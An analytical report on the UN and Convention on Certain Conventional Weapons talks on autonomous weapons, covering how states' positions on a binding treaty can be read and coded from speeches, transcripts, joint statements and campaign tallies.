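# How states divide over autonomous weapons: what their statements at the UN weapons talks show

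## What are the talks on autonomous weapons, and who takes part?

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2023, the UN General Assembly in New York has also passed resolutions on the same subject. No treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons, and states mainly disagree over whether to write one.

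### The weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it in documents of the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The Geneva talks call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. A person may still decide beforehand what kind of target the weapon looks for. The Geneva expert group kept such systems in the category in its December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025).

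The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and armed forces have for decades owned weapons that meet it. One is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on enemy radar emissions. In some modes, the crew fires it towards an area and its seeker locks on to any suitable radar transmitting there.

Air and missile defence is the disputed case. A system that shoots down incoming missiles often has to react faster than a person can, and it counts as autonomous under the standard wording. Several states want it left out. In views submitted to the UN Secretary-General and summarised in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), they argued that these systems are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms (the same input always gives the same output), and have caused no legal controversy in decades of use. These reasons give some support for treating missile defence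 leniently, but less for excluding it from the definition, since the standard wording does not depend on what a weapon is for.

How a state defines an autonomous weapon can determine whether it counts as having any. Until recently the British defence ministry reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that the ministry could say it had no such weapons and planned none. States have also argued over the word "lethal", because some hold that lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon and not on the weapon's design. They agreed on a working description only in September 2026.

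### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. It is a framework treaty, which means that the convention itself contains general provisions, such as how to join and how to add to it, while the bans and limits are in protocols attached to it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five protocols in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party to the convention can propose another protocol.

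Parties choose which protocols to join. Of the 128 parties in March 2025, 117 had joined the protocol on incendiary weapons, 111 the one on blinding lasers and 99 the one on explosive remnants, by the count in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. But a state that doesn't intend to join can still stop the others from adopting it, because the CCW works by consensus. One objecting nation can block a mandate or decision there, while the General Assembly decides by majority, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

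The consensus rule applies to much more than treaty texts. In September 2025 the regional groups could not find anyone to chair that year's annual meeting. A Ugandan ambassador took the post on the understanding that the parties would cut the meeting from three days to one and drop the general debate, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025).

According to the list in that report, 85 of the 128 parties attended, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Egypt, which signed the convention in 1981 but never ratified it, took part as a signatory, and five other states observed. The ICRC, the European Union and campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots also observed. The expert group on autonomous weapons is open to the same kinds of participants, but states can contest the terms on which campaigners take part. According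 to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia accepted the rules of procedure in August 2026 only on the understanding that the arrangement would lapse if non-governmental groups politicised the work or accused states.

### What success looks like: the 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty cite the CCW's Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, as their main precedent. The CCW's first Review Conference adopted it on 13 October 1995. Review Conferences take place roughly every five years and can adopt protocols and set new mandates. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives an insider's account by a senior lawyer at the ICRC, which had campaigned for the ban.

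In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring blinding laser weapons illegal. A few interested states opposed the idea, and most of the rest thought the weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law, and published the findings. By January 1995 twenty-five countries supported a protocol, but the United States opposed having one at all. Because the talks required consensus, its opposition alone could have blocked the protocol.

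American policy changed in Washington. In May 1995, Human Rights Watch published a report on the laser systems being developed in the United States. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, and the Pentagon reviewed its position. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, it announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and would support negotiations. China, which had also not declared its position, proved ready to negotiate.

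To reach agreement, states accepted a narrow text. Its definition of the banned weapon closely followed the Pentagon's wording. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need verification, and the proposal failed. The final text did ban transfer. The protocol allows lasers for range-finding or for use against optical equipment, even where they blind someone incidentally, and in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Arkin (1995) was quick to point out loopholes. Still, the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that same October. Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify the protocol in January 1998, which brought it into force six months later, according to an ICRC statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998). Doswald-Beck considered this the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon before anyone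 used it in battle.

In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC now presents Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, as a model for autonomous weapons. The comparison holds for the procedure, since the CCW can produce a ban when the main objector changes its mind, but it holds less well for the weapons. Blinding lasers were one narrow type that had barely reached the market, and the armies that gave them up kept every other military laser. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature of many weapons, and the ICRC itself describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast.

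### The General Assembly

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, including the 67 that are outside the CCW and can only observe its talks. Iran, North Korea, Indonesia, Egypt and Nigeria are among those 67. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly. They pass by majority vote, so no single state can block them.

A General Assembly resolution does not legally oblige any state to give up a weapon. The Assembly can request reports, convene consultations or open treaty negotiations of its own, but states that voted no can ignore the result. In their 2024 submissions to the Secretary-General, several governments valued the Assembly for its inclusive membership. Others warned that parallel talks would fragment the work, and several valued the Geneva group because it includes the states with the most advanced capabilities.

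### From 2014 to 2026

The first informal meeting of experts lasted four days in May 2014, and two more followed in 2015 and 2016. The CCW's parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is a meeting of government delegations open to every party. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with 86 countries present, according to *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025). The group agreed ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019. Because of the pandemic, the group produced no report in 2020. In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It was to meet for ten days a year and finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The group needed all thirty days of meetings, and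 reached consensus under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, during the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). It sent its text to the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, which was to decide what should follow.

The 2019 principles were the group's main result before the 2023 mandate, and most of them are modest. In them, the group affirmed that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how wars are fought, applies fully to these weapons, and that humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The eleventh principle, on human–machine interaction, came closest to addressing what states disputed. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states could not agree on what type and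 degree of human control to require, and that the US delegation had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from that year's report.

*Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, is harsher about the principles. The group observed that no state had ever argued that humanitarian law did not apply, so affirming that it does settled no dispute. It also noted that the last principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject rather than the appropriate forum, which left open the possibility of talks at the UN in New York.

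### The law in dispute

Three rules of humanitarian law govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an operation to verify targets, to choose means that spare civilians where feasible, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

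The law requires the commander to weigh proportionality, as Article 36 pointed out, so campaigners misplace the duty when they object, as they sometimes do, that a machine cannot weigh it. The harder problem is whether a commander who activates the weapon knows enough to do so. Estimating civilian harm requires knowing who or what the weapon will strike, when and where, and the ICRC argues that users of these weapons will often not know this. Russia and the United States replied in the 2019 debates that autonomy could improve compliance with the law, such as through greater precision, while Brazil, Chile and Pakistan saw a risk of undermining it. How much control a lawful attack requires probably depends on the setting. The user of a weapon that searches for warships for an hour in empty sea faces far fewer unknowns than the user of one that searches for fighters in a town.

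A fourth duty applies before any fighting starts. Article 36, which gave the campaign group its name, is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States that think existing law is sufficient rely heavily on these legal reviews. But no rule specifies how to conduct them, and states don't have to publish the results. Software that behaves unpredictably is also difficult to review in advance.

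The duty of legal review does not bind all states in the same way. It comes from Additional Protocol I, which binds only the states that join it, and the United States, India and Israel have not ratified it. The basic rules on attacks still bind these three states as customary law, which applies to all states because states generally follow it and accept it as law. Whether the full duty of legal review is also customary law is contested. The 2019 principle on legal review opens with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", which the organisation Article 36 read as restating the treaty duty without implying that it binds states outside the treaty.

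### Two tiers, and two kinds of instrument

Most proposals for new rules follow a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates all others. Many states told the Secretary-General in 2024 that they supported this approach, but the term covers different plans. In the narrowest version, the first tier bans only weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law. Several governments noted that such weapons are in effect illegal already, so a government can endorse the two-tier approach without accepting any new prohibition. The ICRC's first tier would go further and ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Its second tier would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

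States also disagree over legal form. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol, and a state that ratifies one and then breaks it violates international law. A political instrument, usually a declaration, records what governments intend to do. It needs no ratification and can take effect the day they endorse it, but breaking it has no legal consequence. France and Germany chose a political instrument in 2019, when they presented the eleven guiding principles, unchanged, as a declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping. Some governments want neither kind and say existing law is enough. The "instrument" in the 2023 mandate could become a protocol or a declaration. This ambiguity allowed governments with opposite aims to work on the same draft for three years.

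## How can a state's position be read from what it says?

Governments with opposite aims can all support an "instrument", so a reader can learn little about a state's position from its support for one. The reader also needs to know whether the state wants the instrument to be binding, what it wants the instrument to prohibit and where it wants the negotiations to take place. Some kinds of document are much better sources for this than others.

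### What each kind of evidence shows

Most of the evidence is national statements, short speeches that a diplomat gives on behalf of one government. They show what the government chose to stress that day, which may not include the point in dispute. On 8 September 2026, four days after the expert group agreed its report, states met to prepare for the November Review Conference. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the United Kingdom welcomed the report and hoped for a mandate that would build on it. The British delegate did not say whether states should now negotiate, or whether the result should be binding.

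Each government that signs a joint statement can presumably accept every sentence in it, but nobody outside the group can tell which sentences each one cares about. The wording often goes only as far as the most reluctant signatory allows, so it may understate what the others want.

Working papers are more precise, because governments draft them in advance and circulate them in writing, but their format can mislead. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), an archive run by a disarmament group, includes draft articles on prohibitions and other measures submitted by eleven states, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Although draft articles look like the start of a treaty, the United States wants a non-binding instrument and proposed five more years of expert work to develop one, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will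 say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

Every UN member can vote on the same text at the same time in the General Assembly, so states are easier to compare by their votes than by their speeches. But a state has to vote on the resolution as a whole, and one that votes for further consultations may not support a treaty. A delegate can use an explanation of vote to say which paragraph the government disliked. Explanations are optional, and governments with reservations have more reason to give one.

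The submissions governments sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 are longer, give more of the legal reasoning, and include views from states outside the CCW. But governments chose whether to write, and some may have changed their positions since. Summaries are a poor substitute for the originals. Stop Killer Robots warned in its *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024) that its short entries could not reflect every nuance and might contain translation errors.

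It isn't always obvious who speaks for a state, either. *A compilation of materials apparently reflective of states' views*, by HLS PILAC, a project at Harvard Law School, includes everything from formal statements to the views of officials who at least appeared able to speak for their government. That range suits a collection meant for further research, but it is too broad for coding positions, because a minister and a delegate may contradict each other.

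### Five variables

Much of the debate treats a state's position as a yes or no to a treaty. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers have become stuck on whether to write a treaty and need more nuance. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) breaks policy options down under headings that include scope of obligation.

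Position coding turns what a state says into a value on a defined scale, by written rules. The scheme below uses five variables.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Is new law needed? | No; existing law needs clarifying; yes; not stated |
| Legal form | Non-binding; mixed or open; binding; not stated |
| Next mandate | Discuss; elaborate; negotiate; not stated |
| What to prohibit | Nothing new; weapons that cannot be used lawfully; further classes, such as weapons that target people; prohibitions wanted but unspecified; not stated |
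| Forum | CCW only; CCW preferred; another forum acceptable or preferred; not stated |

A mandate to discuss commits states to more meetings. A mandate to elaborate means they work on the content of an instrument but have not agreed to conclude one, while a mandate to negotiate is an instruction to settle a final text. A state is classed as "CCW only" if it objects to moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and as "CCW preferred" if it praises the convention without objecting to other forums.

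Keeping the variables separate matters because states combine them in unexpected ways that don't fit well on a single scale from "for a treaty" to "against". Singapore, for example, told the September meeting that it shared the aspiration for binding rules, but that a premature treaty without the states that have significant capabilities would hardly be effective. It mentioned more detailed expert work as an option.

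The rules for assigning values matter as much as the values. A coder following a strict rule counts only what the delegate explicitly asked for in the speech, while one following a generous rule also counts what the speech implies and what the state's regional group has said.

### Three speeches from 8 September 2026

Norway asked the Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate an instrument. Its delegate said a legally binding instrument should "be an aim of those negotiations", but that the mandate should also leave room for guidelines and other practical measures. Norway clearly prefers binding rules but did not make them a condition. A researcher who classifies states by preference will record Norway as "binding", while one who classifies them by what they asked the conference to decide will record it as "mixed or open".

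Italy named no legal form. Its delegate called the CCW the appropriate forum and hoped for "an agreed approach progressing towards effective multilateral governance". Earlier in the speech he said that the group's description of the weapons was broad enough to refine "in the negotiation of a future instrument". That remark makes Italy a supporter of negotiations under the generous rule, but not under the strict one, because he mentioned negotiations in passing and did not ask for them. Other documents are of little help. Italy and Norway had both signed a 2025 working paper on the "human element", but we can't infer from their agreement on human control what legal form either wants.

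South Africa wanted "a clear negotiating mandate" and cautioned against moving the subject outside the convention. It did not say in this speech that the result should be binding. But in March the African members of the CCW had declared as a group that they supported a legally binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). South Africa counts as a treaty supporter only if the coder attributes the group's position to it.

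Where the two rules disagree, the table gives the strict code first.

| Variable | Norway | Italy | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is new law needed? | Yes | Not stated | Not stated / yes |
| Legal form | Mixed / binding | Not stated | Not stated / binding |
| Next mandate | Negotiate | Not stated / negotiate | Negotiate |
| What to prohibit | Wanted, unspecified | Not stated | Not stated |
| Forum | CCW preferred | CCW preferred | CCW only |

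The number of states here coded as insisting on a binding treaty ranges from zero on a strict reading to two on a generous one. For negotiations, the range is two to three. The forum code also matters in practice, because if one objector blocks a negotiating mandate in Geneva, a state coded "CCW only" may not follow the others to New York, even if it wants to negotiate.

### Errors in the transcripts

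The UN makes these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and warns that they are not official records. Some of the errors would change how a coder records a state's position. At the September meeting the chair gave the floor to Brazil, but the next speech in the transcript begins with "The ASEAN delegation", meaning the association of Southeast Asian states. The speaker then called for a legally binding protocol, so a careless coder would attribute that demand to every ASEAN member, including Singapore, which warned against a premature treaty later that morning. Later, the transcript has "NATO" expressing concern that the report omits crucial safeguards, when the speaker was from Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation.

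Speeches also appear without speaker labels. The French delegate's speech can be attributed only because the chair thanked France afterwards. The abbreviation "LAWS" is transcribed as "laws", "loss" and "LOBs", so a simple word search doesn't work. In the transcript of the opening session, also from the United Nations (2026), a document number appears as "CCW stroke conf dot VI I stroke PC stroke one".

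Transcripts can also omit words, which is harder to notice than a wrong word. One South African sentence breaks off after "difficult to justify returning" and resumes partway through a different point about building on the progress so far. The missing words probably described the kind of mandate South Africa would reject, which is what the third variable records, so a coder needs the written statement or the audio to fill the gap. English transcripts of speeches given in Russian, French or Spanish are also translations, so fine distinctions between "negotiate", "elaborate" and "develop" deserve little weight unless a written text confirms them.

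### How the campaign's monitor counts

The most widely quoted totals come from Automated Decision Research, which Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes as the campaign's own monitoring and research team, created in 2021. It tracks whether countries support a legally binding instrument in general. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, gave its April 2025 figures as 129 countries in favour, 12 opposed and 54 undecided, out of 195. By September 2026 the number in favour was 130. That number includes every state that has expressed general support at any time since the monitoring began.

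The figure of "over 70" is a narrower count of the states that say they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the text the expert group was drafting. By the end of 2025, 46 states had said so, most of them through a joint statement by 42 countries. The monitor found 26 more at the March 2026 session, partly through the African group, and another four when 47 countries joined an updated statement. That makes 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (55%).

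Some of the 76, as the monitor pointed out, had never explicitly supported a legal instrument, so the 76 are not simply the keenest members of the 130. They were ready to negotiate, with the legal form of the result still open. The drafts they endorsed were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, and the monitor published its count on 4 September, before the group adopted a weaker final text. Norway, Brazil and Mexico said four days later that this text was still enough to start from, so the weaker wording probably lost few supporters. But nobody had yet asked the 76 about the final version.

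Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published in November midway through the Review Conference, gives a lower count than the earlier 130. The 130 includes states outside the CCW and declarations made years earlier, while the 98 relates to one conference, so the drop does not mean that 32 states changed their minds. If all 98 are CCW parties, they make up 77% of the membership. If some are merely open to a binding instrument, the total combines two values of the legal-form variable, and fewer than 98 would insist on a treaty.

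These distinctions tend to disappear when others repeat the figures. Edwards described the 70-odd states as ready to move forward with negotiations, but didn't mention the text their support was based on. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the figure of 76 directly after a sentence about a legally binding instrument, which could lead readers to assume that all 76 support a treaty. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, describes "around 100 nations" as backing "the move". The conference decided by consensus, meaning no party formally objected to the decision, so the 100 are more likely the states that wanted binding rules. The 76 are also easy to confuse with the 70 countries in Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous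 weapons systems* (2022), whose statement the campaign called a building block towards a treaty.

### Groups, silence and the compiler's interest

A single group statement can add many states to the count of those supporting a position. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 125 states, has repeatedly called for a binding instrument since 2018. India is a member, yet in September 2026 it asked only for the expert group to "continue deliberations". A reasonable rule is to use the group's statement for members that have said nothing themselves, and a state's own words where the two differ.

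Many states do not speak at the talks. By the monitor's count, 53 states had spoken in a national capacity by the last morning of the expert group's final session, well under half of the CCW's members. Some silent governments have no view, while others have one but leave the speaking to allies or lack the staff to attend. The monitor's "undecided" group combines all of these with states that have thought about a treaty and hesitate, which is why the scheme above uses "not stated".

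A state may also stay silent on purpose. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speakers at the General Assembly's talks in New York in May 2025. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all spoke after the briefing on the Geneva group, but none is listed as speaking in the sessions on security, technology and ethics. All five say a lot about security in Geneva, so they may have stayed silent in New York because they want to keep the subject in Geneva.

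Nigeria, Egypt, Iran and Indonesia spoke in New York but are outside the CCW and have no say in its decisions. They should be included in a count of world opinion but left out of a count meant to show what the CCW might adopt. Neither count shows which states dominate the discussion. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, the monitor classed 13 as supporters of a legal instrument, 8 as non-supporters and 5 as undeclared. Non-supporters are a far larger share of these 26 than of the world's states.

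Stop Killer Robots (2026), the organisation behind the monitor, said in August 2026 that "nothing less" than a move to negotiating a binding instrument was acceptable. A cumulative count suits that aim because a state is added after expressing general support once, and the compiler does not have to check whether the support has lasted. However, the monitor names the statements it relies on, separates CCW parties from other states and discloses the awkward fact about the 76. Anyone who distrusts its totals can recount them. The bigger risk is that people will quote a total without saying what it counts.

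### An earlier list, from 2020

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) instead has a written entry for each of the 97 countries that had set out views in a multilateral forum since 2013. Mary Wareham, who wrote it, was then the campaign's coordinator, according to Stop Killer Robots' *New Human Rights Watch Report*, so she had the same interest in the outcome. She counted 30 countries as having called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and reported the appeals by the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of African states separately.

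The entries record details that a single label leaves out. China is among the 30, though it had clarified that it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. Bolivia is included because of one comment in April 2015, its only one on the subject. Canada is not included because its officials had not supported a new treaty, even though the prime minister had instructed his foreign minister in December 2019 to advance international efforts towards a ban. Belgium's parliament had endorsed a ban on use, but its diplomats had not proposed new law. The entries quote and date the evidence, so readers can apply a different rule to them.

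Part of the increase from 30 states in 2020 to 130 in 2026 comes from a change in what was counted. Human Rights Watch counted states that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the monitor counts states that support a binding instrument, which might prohibit very little. In December 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, put the number of states that had "explicitly called for" a new binding instrument at 66, excluding New Zealand, which had recently joined them. That measure is closer to the monitor's, and the rise from 66 to 130 suggests real growth in support, though less than the rise from 30 does.

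### Do two coders agree?

A standard test of a coding scheme is to have two people apply it separately. Suppose they code 100 states on whether each wants a binding treaty, and each coder finds 50 that do and 50 that don't. They agree that 40 states want one and that another 40 don't, but disagree on the other 20, so their raw agreement is 80%.

Some of that is luck. Two people who each answered yes half the time at random would both say yes for 25% of the states and both say no for another 25%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

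$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they agreed on everything. At 0.6, they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which many researchers would consider too little for firm conclusions about individual states.

The correction matters most when nearly all countries fall into one category. If two coders each picked 12 opponents at random from the monitor's 195 countries, they would agree on 88% of the list, mostly because neither had picked those countries. High raw agreement on "who opposes a treaty?" may therefore mean almost nothing. Kappa also measures only consistency between coders. Two people who both apply the generous rule could agree perfectly about South Africa, and a strict coder would still say they were wrong.

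### Letting software place the states

Automated text scaling estimates positions from the words that speakers use. A common method, Wordfish, assumes that the expected number of times state $i$ uses word $j$ is

$$\lambda_{ij} = \exp(\alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j\theta_i)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ accounts for how much the state says and $\psi_j$ for how common the word is. The state's position is $\theta_i$, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the word distinguishes states at one end of the scale from those at the other. The software estimates all four from the word counts. It can process a decade of speeches the same way and may pick up gradual shifts that a coder with three or four categories would miss.

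Software that compares states by counting their words works badly on short diplomatic speeches. China's contribution on 8 September ran to about 90 words in the transcript, and roughly half of them were thanks and congratulations. The rest included the word "negotiations", but China was talking about how states should agree on the next mandate, not asking for treaty negotiations. Word counts also ignore negation. Russia and Norway both spoke of "prohibitions", but Russia did so to say that it saw no convincing case for more of them. The main axis the software finds may also have little to do with treaties, since it could separate long speeches from short ones, or lawyers from generalists.

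A large language model can follow written coding rules and recognise a negation, so it avoids some of these mistakes. Researchers would need to compare its codes with those of human coders in the same way, and it could not recover words missing from a transcript. The 2024 submissions to the Secretary-General suit either kind of software better than the speeches do, because they are longer and contain fewer courtesies, but they cover only the governments that chose to write.

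## Which states want a binding treaty, and what do they have in common?

Since 2025, governments that want new rules on autonomous weapons have set out their position in joint texts. The signatories extend well beyond the usual supporters of disarmament and include France, Germany and nuclear-armed Pakistan. But the two statements that Brazil read on behalf of more than 40 states do not mention a "legally binding" instrument, so they show which states were ready to negotiate but only roughly which ones want a treaty.

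### The joint statements

Brazil read the first statement to the expert group in September 2025. *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (Brazil, 2025) lists 39 parties to the CCW and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. The 42 states said that the chair's draft, the rolling text, was unfinished but already a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". They were ready to start negotiating within the CCW and thought that negotiators could settle the remaining disputes.

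Of the 39 parties, 19 are European and 12 are Latin American or Caribbean. The other eight are Kazakhstan, Lesotho, Malawi, Nauru, New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and Sierra Leone. Sixteen of the 39 belong to NATO, compared with 14 in Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain did not sign, although it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement as a working paper, now with 44 names. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed. Campaigners' year-end total of 46 combines the two lists. The paper lists Nigeria as a party to the convention, but Nigeria has signed but not ratified it.

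On 31 August 2026, Brazil read an updated statement, drafted with Ireland and Norway, on behalf of 47 states. The automatic UN transcript lists only 41 names, including the newcomers Cameroon and Greece, so it can't show whether any earlier signatories had dropped out. The signatories again considered the draft good enough to negotiate from, but said they were "open to language alternatives that would help build consensus". By the end of that week they had accepted a weaker text.

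Algeria spoke on the same day for the African parties to the CCW. They too considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and asked that further changes not weaken its core. In March the African group had explicitly supported a binding instrument, but Algeria did not repeat this in August. Unlike Brazil, Algeria also said that the new measures should not constrain "the lawful development, acquisition and use" of technologies that states need for their defence. The word "acquisition" suggests that some African governments expect to buy such weapons and don't want a treaty to cut them off from suppliers.

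A state's signature is a poor guide to whether it wants a treaty. Cuba, the Philippines and Sri Lanka called for a legally binding instrument on 7 September 2026, when the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference opened, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). None of them is on the 2025 lists or among the 41 names in the 2026 transcript. Germany has signed every time, but on the meeting's second day its delegate asked only for a mandate "advancing and deepening our collective work on a meaningful instrument".

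### The case for new law

Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Cuba's delegate said so on 7 September, but added that the law was not enough to guarantee meaningful human control. Its drafters assumed that people would decide whom to attack, so they had no reason to specify how long a weapon may search for targets on its own, or how much its user must know about what it will find.

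Britain gave the best answer on 31 August to the fear that nobody would be accountable for an autonomous weapon's actions. "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human," its delegate said. The law binds the person who uses a weapon, whatever the weapon is, so greater autonomy leaves no gap in responsibility. That answer doesn't settle how much control a lawful attack requires, and Russia would rather not settle that internationally. According to the UN transcript of 8 September, its delegate said that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves.

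Treaty supporters expect states to make such choices differently. The *Joint call by the UN Secretary General*, issued with the ICRC's president in 2023, argued that without a specific agreement states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". Austria warned in September 2026 of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". For example, one army could consider an hour of unsupervised searching lawful while another allows a day, and both could claim to be following the same rule.

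However, if the United States, Russia and India stayed outside a treaty, its members would follow one set of rules and the states with many of the most advanced weapons would follow another. India warned against "parallel" sets of rules, and Singapore doubted that a treaty without the most capable states would be effective. The United States proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law, which might bring their interpretations closer without a treaty.

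This objection probably explains why nearly all the supporters want to negotiate in the CCW, where the major powers are members. But that only partly answers the objection, because the major powers would help draft a protocol there and could then decline to join it. Even without them, a treaty would give its members a common reading of the law, which they don't have now and which may matter to allies that fight together.

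Supporters also argue that weapons are reaching the battlefield faster than diplomats are writing rules. Ireland said on 8 September that armed forces were increasingly using autonomous systems in combat, and Mexico said that the legal response had to move as quickly as the technology. There is less evidence of the most worrying use, fully autonomous weapons targeting people. On 25 August, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel told reporters that there was no confirmed evidence of this, although things were moving in that direction, according to a UN (2026) briefing summary. In October, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cited press reports that linked civilian deaths in Ukraine to autonomous weapons. Both accounts may be right, since a weapon with autonomous functions can kill civilians without having selected a person as its target.

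Rapid change can also be a reason to wait. India called for rules that keep pace with the technology, and concluded that the expert group should keep deliberating. A protocol is slow to amend, and one that defined the weapons badly might soon fail to cover important weapons or obstruct useful ones. But the ban on blinding lasers was possible partly because armies had hardly begun to use them. Gisel's remark therefore supports acting soon, even though it weakens the claim that the rules already lag behind warfare.

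### What a treaty should prohibit

Cuba has the most sweeping position. It wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Under the standard definition of autonomous weapons, the ban would outlaw anti-radiation missiles and some air defences, so the reach of a Cuban-style treaty would depend heavily on how it defined its terms.

Others would ban only some autonomous weapons, including those that target people. Sri Lanka asked on 31 August for an "explicit unconditional ban" on weapons that target people, to prevent what it called digital dehumanization. Palestine took the same position a week later. It would also ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Holy See wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any whose use can be expected to kill civilians incidentally. Humanitarian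 law allows incidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive, so the Holy See's rule would hold an autonomous weapon to a stricter standard than a bomber with a crew.

These states want to protect people in this way partly for ethical reasons. They would object to a machine selecting a human being to kill even if it could recognise enemy soldiers without error. They also have a legal concern, because it is illegal to attack a soldier who has surrendered or is badly wounded, and sensors may not detect the surrender or the injury.

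The limits of such a ban are harder to define. A weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews, and a rule against targeting people would presumably permit such a weapon. The rule would then protect soldiers on foot but not soldiers in vehicles. Supporters can reply that a tank is much easier to identify as military than a person is. That is a good argument for the distinction, but it depends on how accurately weapons identify their targets, so a treaty based on it would have less reason to ban a weapon that identified people reliably.

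Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand put more emphasis on a two-tier protocol based on humanitarian law. Brazil wants the first tier to prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate or limit, and it derives this prohibition from existing law. Many of Mexico's priorities belong in the second tier, including stronger provisions on human control, predictability, traceability (being able to reconstruct what a system did and why) and the prevention of bias. New Zealand favours a binding instrument with both tiers, but told the September meeting that it would be pragmatic about how states organise the negotiations.

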